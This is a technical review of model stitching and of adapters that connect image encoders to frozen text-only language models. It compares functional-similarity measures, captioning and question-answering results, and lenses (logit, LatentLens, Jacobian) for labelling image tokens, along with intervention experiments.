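The experiment connected four senders to one receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network that had first learned from unlabelled pictures, and a network trained on pictures with added coloured pixels that revealed the category. The network trained on coloured pixels did barely better than chance on normal pictures, yet under standard stitching it scored as highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the substitutes, its similarity soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper, and the four senders ranked in the expected order.

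The next experiment tested whether a joined network is really using a cue that it shouldn't, which the Correlated tests had left open. The sender had learned ten ImageNet categories and the receiver had learned CIFAR-10, both without the coloured pixels, which the researchers first added when they trained the adapter. At test time, they swapped the pixels for different categories and measured how much agreement with the receiver dropped. Under standard stitching it dropped for every training objective, so the adapter had learned to use a cue new to both networks. With the substitutes, the drop was often close to zero. In transformers, adapters trained on output probabilities still used the pixels to some extent.

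Balogh and Jelasity had found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples, called robust networks, were functionally similar to ordinary ones. With this method, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds, and agreement was highest between pairs of robust networks. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues.

A low score with this method is harder to interpret than a high one. Two ordinary networks can respond alike to every natural photograph but differently to patterns that started as random pixels, and it isn't clear that this difference is evidence that they represent different things. The training can also fail for unrelated reasons. When the researchers joined a large transformer to itself and trained the adapter on output probabilities, the adapter didn't learn the obvious solution of leaving the activations unchanged. They acknowledge that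 there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check their scores against, and that no training objective was best for every architecture. They tested only image classifiers. Like direct matching, the method needs the receiver's own response to each input.

### A good adapter in each direction

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* corrects this differently, arguing that a single adapter can never establish similarity because information can be lost in only one direction. For example, a layer that discards information is itself a perfect adapter from its input to its output, but no adapter can recover the discarded information from the output.

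The argument is about a task Y, such as naming the category of a picture, and two representations, Z₁ and Z₂. They are functionally similar for that task if

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

which means that once you know one of them, the other tells you nothing more about the answer. If Z₁ contains everything that Z₂ contains about Y, a flexible enough adapter can extract it for the receiver. Conversely, an adapter can't create information, so if Z₁ does as well in the receiver as Z₂ does, Z₁ must be at least as informative about Y. The conclusion is that Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar exactly when there is a perfect adapter each way.

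The proof assumes that each receiver makes the best possible use of its own representation and that the adapter can be any function, whereas real stitching uses simple adapters. It also has a gap, because two representations can be equally informative without containing the same information. Suppose the colour of a picture indicates the right one of two answers 90 per cent of the time, its shape also does so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A receiver that is 90 per cent confident in what the shape indicates does just as well if an adapter gives it what the colour indicates, and the same is true in reverse, so there is a perfect adapter each way. But colour and shape together are more informative than either alone, so neither makes the other redundant.

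A second version of the argument deals with limited adapters by counting only usable information, which is information that a given family of predictors can extract. The usable information that Z₂ adds to Z₁ is defined to equal the joined network's loss minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if that difference is negative. The two-way requirement is then correct for simple adapters too, but largely by definition, because this quantity is the stitching penalty measured as a loss instead of an error rate.

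The experiments covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, with an adapter trained in each direction. Many pairs did about equally well both ways, but a substantial number did much better in one direction than in the other, which supports the point that direction matters. The proposed score is therefore the lower of the two directions' results, each measured as the joined network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's.

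The networks that Smith and colleagues started with would have met this requirement. On the Correlated images, the Colour and Digit networks each worked in the other with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. By the definition above, that is the right result, because colour and shape each determine the answer completely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines similarity relative to a task, and a more detailed task is harder to pass. In tests with CIFAR-100, pairs of layers were almost always at least as similar for sorting pictures into 20 broad categories as for sorting them into 100 narrow ones. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the whole input. A representation of colour alone would fail this task for any picture containing a digit, because the same red background can appear behind a seven or a one.

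## Images fed to a language model trained only on text

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, so an adapter can succeed by finding one suitable pattern for each answer. This shortcut is much harder with a language model, which can produce any sentence. Even so, researchers have used adapters to connect image networks to language models trained only on text, and the combined systems can describe photographs and answer questions about them. One explanation is that the two networks already represented the world in similar ways. The rival explanation is that the adapter learns to produce whatever inputs make the language model output the right words.

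### How a picture enters a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, passes the sequence of vectors through its layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sender is a vision encoder, a network that typically outputs one vector for each patch of a picture. The adapter converts these into image tokens, vectors of the same length as the word vectors. The language model then computes

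G(T(v₁), …, T(vₙ), e(w₁), …, e(wₘ)),

where the v's are the encoder's vectors, T is the adapter, the e(w)'s are the vectors for the words of a question, and G is the language model. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this design typical of current models that handle both pictures and text, although developers now usually train the language model on pictures as well.

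Researchers usually train the adapter by task-loss matching on captioned photographs, adjusting it to raise the probability of each word in the caption. They can't use direct matching because a text-only model has no layers that take in pictures. The adapter can put an image token anywhere in the input space, including places that don't match any word's vector.

### Frozen and MAGMA

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built a system called Frozen around a language model with 7 billion parameters. They froze the language model and trained a vision encoder from scratch on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder turned each picture into two image tokens. They then tested the system on answering questions about photographs, a task it had not been trained to do. In some tests they put worked examples in the prompt.

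| Version | Correct, no examples | Correct, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Trained with blacked-out pictures | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Language model trained too | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Everything trained from scratch | 0% | 0% |

Adding the picture raised the score by only 3 to 5 points, so most of the score came from what the language model could guess from the question alone. Training the language model as well made the results worse. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to there being far fewer captions than texts the model had originally learned from.

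In one of the paper's selected examples, the prompt contains a picture of an aeroplane and a question about who invented it, and Frozen's answer is the Wright brothers. The captions used general words such as "person" in place of names, so this fact must have come from the text training. The example also suggests that the language model can combine image tokens with a question, not just produce a caption from them.

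*MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) combined GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, with CLIP, a vision encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers continued to train the encoder and inserted small trained layers inside GPT-J. They kept GPT-J's original weights frozen, but the added layers slightly changed its computation. These layers improved the results only a little. Averaged over four sets of questions, the best version with them scored 22.6 and the version without them scored 20.4.

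### A single linear map

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, simplified the design further by freezing both GPT-J and the vision encoder and training only one linear map between them. They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP learned from full captions, NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort pictures into named categories, and BEIT learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

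The caption score in the table is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used to describe the picture. The animal test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a caption was correct if it named the right animal. The prompt for the questions included four examples.

| Encoder | Caption score | Animals named | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
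| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No picture | – | – | 37.0% |

With CLIP, the linear map gave better captions than Merullo and colleagues' own trained version of MAGMA, which scored 47.5. BEIT had been trained without words or labels, but its captions were still much better than those from random weights. However, GPT-J answered questions less accurately with BEIT's image tokens than with no image. When the researchers used a BEIT that had also been trained to classify images, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0, so the low score was due to BEIT's training, not its architecture.

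When a caption based on BEIT's encoding named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, which on average shared 62 per cent of the listed properties with the animal in the picture, compared with 68 per cent for NF-ResNet-50 and 59 per cent for CLIP. Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models learn structurally similar concepts. They think the similarity between GPT-J and an encoder trained only on pictures is mostly limited to coarse visual properties, and that an encoder needs some training with language to pass on exact categories.

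The animal test doesn't require that conclusion. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers, more than enough for an affine map to send each of the 50 animals to a separate target. The vectors from CLIP and NF-ResNet-50 also form tight clusters, one for each animal, while BEIT's cluster by traits such as habitat or having flippers. If the clustering explanation that Smith and colleagues gave for their classifiers applies here, CLIP should succeed and BEIT should confuse similar animals, even if GPT-J's representations of animals are arranged quite differently. The captions are stronger evidence than the animal names because they cover many more things than one map could place independently.

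Merullo and colleagues also warn about what they call runoff. If GPT-J recognises a beach, its caption may also mention someone building a sandcastle, because those words often occur together in text. Even if that's correct, on the joint view the image tokens didn't represent a sandcastle if no information about it reached GPT-J.

### A much larger receiver

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a preprint from the company Base Labs. They took the vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, from another company's model, Kimi K2.6. The adapter has about 50 million parameters, 0.007 per cent as many as the language model. They trained the adapter on 131,072 conversations about pictures, then by reinforcement learning on pictures of written maths problems,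 rewarding correct answers.

This experiment provides less evidence than BEIT does about what vision alone can share with language, because the encoder had already worked with Kimi's language model. The researchers also made their starting adapter by converting the one that had connected the two.

They tested the system on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which contain university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures, and on BLINK, which tests visual skills such as judging depth. They also used a second large receiver, Nemotron-3-Ultra. Each entry in the last two columns gives the score without the picture, then with it.

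| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% → 71.4% | 60.9% → 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% → 56.8% | 39.7% → 56.9% |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.9% | 41.7% → 50.9% | 41.2% → 56.6% |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.1% | 37.8% → 39.6% | 38.1% → 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 answers many MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the picture, so the fair measure of the adapter's contribution is the gain over its score without pictures, which was 14.5 points. With GLM-5.3, the gain was 21 points. When the researchers added heavy noise to the pictures, GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 41.3 per cent, about what it scored with no picture, so the GLM-5.3 system depends on what is in the picture. But the main runs used one random seed each, and the researchers didn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

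The gain of 1.8 points on questions with several pictures is too small to distinguish from chance. GLM-5.2 gave no answer that the scoring program could read on 44.5 per cent of these questions, compared with 1.7 per cent for the same questions without pictures. Lee and colleagues trained the adapter only on single pictures, and they conclude that such training doesn't produce the ability to compare pictures at any model size. Eichenberg and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in MAGMA. But Nemotron gained 8.8 points on these tasks, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion seems too general.

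In the relative reflectance task, the model judges which of two marked points has the darker surface. GLM-5.2 did worse with the picture than without it, scoring 28.4 per cent instead of 42.5. Lee and colleagues describe this as visual information arriving but being "overridden by the prior", meaning the model's expectations from text. That explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well, because if those expectations had overridden the picture, the score should have stayed near 42.5 per cent, as it did for the smaller Qwen3-32B, which scored 41.0. They also say that reasoning about the picture leads the model to abandon its text-based answer, which is more plausible. The image tokens might misrepresent the surfaces, or GLM-5.2 might draw the wrong conclusion from accurate tokens, and we can't tell which from the score.

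### What the frozen receiver contributes

Lee and colleagues also trained adapters for four sizes of Qwen3, another family of language models, with the same encoder, data and method.

| Receiver | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | BLINK, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.9% | 49.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3% | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.3% | 62.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 64.2% | 52.6% |

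Accuracy without pictures hardly changed with size, so the larger receivers did better because they made better use of the pictures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher than Qwen3-14B on MMMU-Pro, but they were trained differently and could write answers of up to 131,072 tokens, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3. The extra room to reason may explain some of the difference.

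The researchers attribute the gains from scale almost entirely to the language model, because the adapter is about the same size for each model. This is probably right for MMMU-Pro, which requires knowledge of subjects such as accounting. But each receiver had its own adapter, and the signal that trains an adapter passes through the receiver. A larger receiver might therefore also produce a better adapter.

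Further training of the adapter greatly improved some visual skills. Training it on 1,000 examples of matching points between pictures raised GLM-5.2's score on that BLINK task from 26.2 to 56.4 per cent. The encoder and the language model hadn't changed, so the encoder's output must already have contained useful information, and GLM-5.2 must already have been able to use it. The original adapter hadn't passed it on in a suitable form. Qwen3-32B improved almost as much, to 53.5 per cent.

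The receiving model mattered more in a task that involved matching corresponding parts of different objects. The same kind of adapter training raised GLM-5.2's score from 23.7 to 40.3 per cent, but Qwen3-32B's only from 26.6 to 28.1. GLM-5.2's reflectance score improved to 35.8 per cent, which still looks worse than its result from text alone, though the researchers scored the two tests differently.

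These results suggest that the receiver contributes knowledge, reasoning and a fixed set of ways to respond to its inputs, while the adapter selects what to pass on from the encoder and converts it into a form that produces a useful response. Both explanations of why the adapter works are compatible with this, but they differ on whether the adapter finds a correspondence that already existed.

### Shared structure

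Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. Their evidence is that larger vision and language models agree more about which things are similar. For example, if a vision model places two photographs close together, a larger language model is more likely to place their captions close together.

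Suppose a vision model places cats at 0, dogs at 1 and cars at 5 along a line, and a language model places the words "cat", "dog" and "car" at 15, 16 and 20. Only one pairing preserves all the distances, and the adapter T(v) = 15 + v produces it. In principle, a researcher could find this adapter from the distances alone, without captioned pictures. This would not work for the earlier toy example of colours and digits, because two points are equally far apart whichever way round we pair them.

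Real vision and language models agree much less closely than this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that more capable language models align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but they still align much less than two models of the same kind do. Alignment also depends on the training text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a network with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany web images, aligned better with vision models (0.184) than Qwen2.5-72B did (0.154).

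*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) tried to find the correspondence directly. A linear map learned from known pairs of pictures and words matched concrete nouns with high precision, and verbs and adjectives less well. Without known pairs, every algorithm failed. An algorithm that started from a noisy version of the correct map could often recover the original, so there is probably some shared structure, but not enough for these algorithms to find the map from scratch.

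Lee and colleagues found a poor match even between language models. When they fitted an affine map from Kimi's word vectors to those of the Qwen3 models, the squared error on held-out tokens was 77 to 89 per cent of the vectors' total squared length. This is only weak evidence against Huh and colleagues, because input vectors might differ while deeper layers agree. But the mismatch means an adapter can't rely on a common arrangement of word vectors where the image tokens enter.

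### Whatever inputs work

The rival explanation has a precedent in prefix tuning, where a researcher trains a few input vectors to make a language model perform a task while its weights stay fixed. The vectors needn't correspond to any words. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe Frozen as a version of prefix tuning in which the vectors vary with the picture. On this explanation, the adapter needs an image encoder that distinguishes different things and a language model that it can prompt to name them, but the two models needn't organise those things in the same way.

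*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It studies a common procedure that first trains an adapter between frozen networks, then trains the adapter and language model together. Most of the benefit of the first stage came from 10 to 20 per cent of its 558,000 captioned pictures. The researchers also trained two adapters from the same starting weights on different collections of pictures, and averages of the two worked at least as well as either. They conclude that the first stage only puts picture vectors roughly where the language model can use them, and that many adapters do this equally well.

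Averaging two adapters that started from different random weights lowered the caption score from about 80 to 0.7. Each adapter has a hidden layer whose neurons can be reordered without changing the output, so two adapters can compute the same function with different weights, and averaging those weights can produce an adapter that no longer computes it. The low score therefore doesn't show that the two adapters had learned different correspondences.

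Gröger and colleagues then built an adapter without any captioned pictures. They found the 512 directions along which the picture vectors vary most and the 512 along which the word vectors vary most, paired them in order, and rescaled each to match the spread on the other side. After the second stage of training, the results equalled or nearly equalled those of the usual method. These results don't show that shared structure allows pictures to be matched to words without captions, because the adapter doesn't pair pictures of dogs with the word "dog". A direction of greatest variation can be written pointing either way, and the method cannot determine which way in the picture vectors corresponds to which in the word vectors. The language model most likely learned to pair pictures with words in the second stage, when it was no longer frozen.

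The evidence is mixed when the language model stays frozen. The rival explanation fits the findings that the adapter needs training on captions and that encoders work better if they already separate named categories. Shared structure better explains how one linear map can handle so many different scenes, and perhaps why image tokens trained only on captions also help with questions. Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by replacing each noun with another random noun throughout the captions, so that every dog becomes a "spoon" and every spoon a "cloud", and then training the adapter as usual. If the adapter learned the scrambled names as easily as the real ones, existing structure would have contributed very little.

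Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, propose a third explanation, based on the language model's architecture. They fed pictures, video and sound to frozen language models and found that the resulting tokens stayed in different regions from text tokens throughout the network, but that both kinds used many of the same weights. Each layer of a language model adds a small adjustment to the vector it receives, and they think this lets the model refine very different inputs without first turning them into text.

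They measured the overlap by selecting the most important weights for each kind of input, then dividing the number of weights in both selections by the number in either. Two sets of questions about pictures gave an overlap of 0.69, and one of those sets gave 0.67 with audio captions. Much of this overlap could arise by chance, since two random selections would overlap by 0.54 if each contained 70 per cent of the weights, or by 0.33 if each contained half. The measure of importance also depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input. It is more persuasive that the model still worked almost as well on one kind of input after they removed the weights that looked unimportant for another.

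### Neurons that connect pictures with words

A frozen language model that names what is in a picture must do so with neurons that formed during text training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for these neurons in GPT-J, which received images through a single linear map from an image encoder trained without language. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a word in the caption, then determined which words that neuron's output makes more likely. The neurons they found responded to particular visual concepts across different pictures, made related words more likely, and had a systematic causal effect on captions.

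These neurons therefore do well in both input and intervention tests. A label such as "horse" would describe both what activates the neuron and how it affects the output, as the joint view requires. But the method selects neurons that contribute to the right word, and some must exist whenever a frozen model produces a correct caption. Their response to the same concept in many pictures is stronger evidence.

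Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied similar neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that handle pictures and text. They scored a neuron's contribution to a word as

s = a(u · w),

where a is the neuron's activation just before the model outputs the word, w is the vector that the neuron adds to later layers when active, and u is the vector that the model uses to score that word. To make a caption say one word instead of another, they changed w so that it favoured the new word. This alters what the neuron does while leaving its response to the picture alone. On the use view, the edit changes the neuron's meaning, while on the source view it doesn't. In other tests, disturbing a few of these neurons sometimes turned the captions into gibberish, so their effects may extend well beyond one concept.

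Shared structure would also predict that a neuron active for a picture of a horse should be active for the word "horse" in ordinary text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond strongly to both image tokens and text tokens for matching concepts, as well as neurons that respond to pictures and hardly at all to text, and others that do the reverse. If the language model was trained on pictures, matching responses could be a result of that training. If it was frozen, they would mean that the adapter activates a concept the model already had, although an adapter trained only to elicit the right words might well do that too.

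## Three ways of putting words to image tokens

Researchers also label the image tokens themselves, but the labels depend on the method. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked at a picture of printed text in which one patch shows the word "couch". Their method labels that patch's vector "couch", which describes the picture. An older method, the logit lens, describes what the language model might output next, so it labels the vector "potato", a likely word to come after "couch".

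Researchers call a method for putting words to image tokens a lens. An image token's vector changes as it passes through the language model, so they can apply a lens at any layer and get different words at each.

### What each lens computes

To predict the next word, a language model multiplies the vector from its last layer by an output vector for each word in its vocabulary, which gives each word a score called a logit. The logit lens applies the same output vectors to an earlier layer's vector, skipping the remaining layers. A related method compares the earlier vector with the input vectors that the model looks up for each word it receives.

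Krojer and colleagues think neither set of word vectors is the natural comparison for a vector in the middle of the network. For their method, LatentLens, they ran 2.99 million short descriptions of photographs through the language model and stored the vectors that the words produced at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per layer for each vocabulary entry. For each image token, they find the five stored vectors most similar to its vector, from any of those layers. The vector for a patch showing part of a tower might be closest to the one for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

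The Jacobian lens measures how much the final score for a word such as "dog" changes when one number in an image token's vector is raised slightly. Repeating this for every number gives a vector of rates. The rates vary with the context, so researchers average them over many inputs. The token scores highly for "dog" if its vector points the same way as the average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models and averaging over a thousand text prompts. They included effects on words the model would output later as well as the next one.

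| Method | Score for a word w |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | u_w · h |
| Comparison with input vectors | cos(h, e_w) |
| LatentLens | cos(h, r), where r is a stored vector for w in a sentence |
| Jacobian lens | v_w · h, where v_w is the average of ∂(u_w · h_final)/∂h |

Here h is the vector to label, h_final is the last layer's vector, and u_w and e_w are the output and input vectors for w. The Jacobian lens is a first-order method, meaning it treats the rest of the network as if doubling a change to h always doubled the effect.

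A small example shows how the lenses can give different results. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "grass". An image token has the vector h = (0.2, 1), and the remaining layers swap the two numbers.

The logit lens doesn't account for the swap, so it scores "dog" at 0.2 and "grass" at 1, and its label is "grass". But the last layer's vector will be (1, 0.2), which gives "dog" the higher score. With the Jacobian lens, v_dog is (0, 1), because only the second number affects the final score for "dog", and v_grass is (1, 0). The scores are then 1 for "dog" and 0.2 for "grass", so the label is "dog". For LatentLens, suppose the stored vectors are (0.1, 0.6) for "paw" in "the puppy's paw" and (0.9, 0.3) for "lawn" in "a freshly cut lawn". Their cosines with h are about 1.00 and 0.50, so the label is "paw".

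The logit lens failed here because it assumes that each coordinate of a vector means the same thing at every layer. An engineer could rewrite a layer in different coordinates and adjust the next layers to compensate, and the network would behave the same. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the Jacobian lens's product, v_w · h, stays the same under any such change. The word the logit lens picks might change, and so might the word LatentLens picks if the new coordinates stretched some directions more than others. In this respect the Jacobian lens is the least arbitrary of the three, but it measures how sensitive the output is to a vector, not what caused the vector.

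### How often the words fit the picture

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 systems. In nine, they trained only the adapter between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The other six were vision-language models that other groups released. For each image token in the test, they showed GPT-5 the picture with a box around the token's patch and its neighbours, along with the top five words from one of the methods. GPT-5 counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was more abstractly related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

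On average across the systems and layers, LatentLens made 68 per cent of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32 per cent for input vectors and 24 per cent for the logit lens. The researchers also judged 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 84 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68.

This standard is lenient. In one variation, Krojer and colleagues instead trained the adapter to make the language model answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. GPT-5 still counted about 38 per cent of tokens as interpretable, although the fitting words were a few generic ones such as "upper" and "background".

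LatentLens also has an advantage over the logit lens because it chooses among whole words from descriptions of photographs, while the logit lens chooses from the entire vocabulary, including word fragments and punctuation. But this advantage can't account for most of the 68 per cent. With the same descriptions, LatentLens made 12 per cent of tokens interpretable when one adapter had been trained for only 100 steps.

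The text vectors most similar to an image token often came from a later layer than the token itself. At the input, image tokens tended to resemble word vectors from around layer 8 or 16, after the model has combined each word with its context. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". They also found that image tokens change much less than text tokens in the early layers. Their explanation is that the encoder and adapter have already combined visual information much as the language model combines words with their context. This would also explain why comparing image tokens with input vectors, which represent words without context, gave poor results.

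A label can fit the picture without predicting how the language model will behave. For four of the systems, the table below shows the percentage of interpretable tokens and the score from 1 to 10 that another language model gave their captions.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B, DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
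| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

DINOv2, the only one of these encoders trained without text, gave the most interpretable tokens and the worst captions. Krojer and colleagues found no correlation between token interpretability and caption quality across their systems.

They also checked one adapter partway through training. After 1,000 steps, 67 per cent of tokens were interpretable at the input and first layer, but only 17 per cent in the deeper layers. The language model was frozen, so its layers had turned tokens that resembled fitting words into tokens that no longer did. By the end of training, about 71 per cent were interpretable across the layers. An image token can therefore resemble the vector for a word without the language model processing it like that word. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether the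 content LatentLens finds affects the model's output.

### A dog on grass

Lee and colleagues applied the other two lenses to GLM-5.2, the large text-only model they had connected to an image encoder. They wanted to know which part of the system turns a picture into concepts. Their first hypothesis was that the language model receives surface features and builds concepts from them over its 78 layers. Their second was that the encoder and adapter already deliver concepts, which the language model only translates into its own vocabulary.

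They took two pictures of dogs on grass and compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at every patch. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. This seems to support the first hypothesis. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches from layer 12, while "grass" scored higher on 70 to 90 per cent of the grass patches throughout.

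Two pictures are a small sample, and a lens might rank one word higher regardless of the picture, so Lee and colleagues ran a further test with six pictures of dogs and six of cats. They measured how often "dog" beat "cat" on the dogs' patches, minus how often it did so on the cats' patches. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer onwards. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. Until about layer 45 it labelled the cats' patches "dog", evidently because it ranked that word higher regardless of the picture.

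Comparing image tokens with the language model's input vectors didn't put words to them either. Lee and colleagues found the most similar input vector for each image token, and the average cosine was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. So GLM-5.2 could answer questions about pictures even though the image tokens it received didn't resemble any of its words. As the tokens passed through the model, the cosine between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 at the last layer, although the two groups remained largely separable.

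Finally, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell object patches from background patches using only the adapter's output. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning it scored a randomly chosen object patch higher than a randomly chosen background patch 96 per cent of the time. Using vectors from later in the language model raised the AUC by at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues concluded that the second hypothesis was right, and that the concepts "arrive from the adapter".

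### What the Jacobian lens can say about origins

The Jacobian lens is poorly suited to locating the origin of a concept because its word vectors incorporate the effects of all the later layers. In the two-number example, it gave "dog" for a vector taken before the swap, even though that vector would have led to "grass" without the swap.

We can make the point more general. Suppose every layer simply multiplies its input by a fixed matrix A, so that the next vector is h′ = Ah. If v′ is the Jacobian lens's vector for "dog" at the next layer, then its vector at this layer is v = Aᵀv′, and

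v · h = (Aᵀv′) · h = v′ · (Ah) = v′ · h′.

The score for "dog" is therefore the same at every layer. If the network ends up favouring "dog", the lens will show this at the first layer, and even at the pixels, regardless of which layer did the useful computation. GLM-5.2 isn't linear, so its scores can change with depth. But the lens replaces the later layers with a linear approximation, and the better the approximation, the less the lens can reveal about where the useful computation happens.

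Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the lens back through the adapter and into the image encoder. This lets them label patches with words, such as object names and colours, before the language model receives anything. By Lee and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest that the concepts arise in the encoder. But if the adapter is linear, the calculation above applies to it too, and the scores just before and after it can differ only by a constant. The lens could in this way label a patch "dog" even in an encoder trained without any words, because the word comes from the language model.

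The adapter's training, which raised the probability of the right words, makes an early match even less surprising. Let g_w be the direction in which a small change to an image token most increases the score of word w. If the right word is y, and p_w is the probability the model gives to each word, then the change to the token that most increases the probability of y is in the direction

g_y − Σ_w p_w g_w.

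The Jacobian lens's vector for y is the average of g_y over many inputs, so training pushes image tokens towards roughly the directions that the lens later checks. This would happen whether the adapter had found an existing correspondence between vision and language or only inputs that work.

If an adapter learned the scrambled captions suggested earlier, in which every dog becomes a "spoon", the Jacobian lens would probably label the dog's patches "spoon" from an early layer, even though the encoder would still be passing on the same information about dogs.

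Lee and colleagues' results still count against the first hypothesis in its strong form. Subtracting the lens's vector for "cat" from its vector for "dog" gives one fixed direction at each layer, and a token's position along this direction at the first layer helps to tell dogs from cats. The information is therefore in a simple form when the tokens enter the language model. The probe supports this without relying on the later layers, although telling an object from its background is much less specific than recognising a dog. Running the same probe on the encoder's output could show how much the adapter contributes.

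The vision side therefore supplies an easily extracted difference between dogs and other things. On the source view, this is enough for the label "dog". On the use view, the label also depends on the language model's later layers, because they determine that this difference leads to the word "dog" rather than "spoon".

The result also doesn't extend to Lee and colleagues' smaller systems. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and less well in deeper layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, it succeeded only near the end of the network. These systems also answered correctly. Perhaps their adapters delivered less information, or perhaps the later layers used image tokens in such context-dependent ways that the average directions were uninformative. The lens can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

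### Changing what the model reports

Intervening on the image tokens is a better test of whether the language model acts on a label. Lee and colleagues took twelve pictures of dogs and added the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat", scaled to a fifth of the tokens' average length, to the tokens covering the dog. They did this at two layers for each picture, for a total of 24 trials.

In 22 to 24 of the trials, "cat" overtook "dog" in the model's scores, and its generated answer also changed to "cat". The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the intervention left at least some other information about the image intact. Adding the same direction to the question tokens instead never changed the answer.

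They also tried three other directions at the same strength: a random one, the output vector for "cat", and the difference between the average image tokens for cats and for dogs. None of these changed the answer in more than one trial out of 24. The difference between the averages describes how pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs inside the language model, so on the source view there is good reason to label it "cat", even though it had little effect on the answer. It might have worked at a higher strength, since averages taken from photographs also include irrelevant differences, such as cats appearing indoors more often.

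The successful direction had an advantage because the researchers chose it for its expected effect on the score for "cat". The experiment shows that the first-order prediction holds for a fairly large change, and that the model will report a cat when this direction is present. It doesn't show that real cats produce the direction, which the joint view also requires. The dog-and-cat reading test gives some evidence of that, so for GLM-5.2 the label "dog" meets both of the joint view's requirements reasonably well.

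In the Qwen3 systems, the same interventions changed the answer in at most one of 12 trials at any strength, even for pictures the systems normally got right. Lee and colleagues also report that a direction could sometimes distinguish pictures in these systems even though adding it didn't change the output. They don't attribute the difference from GLM-5.2 to size, because the models also differ in family and training.

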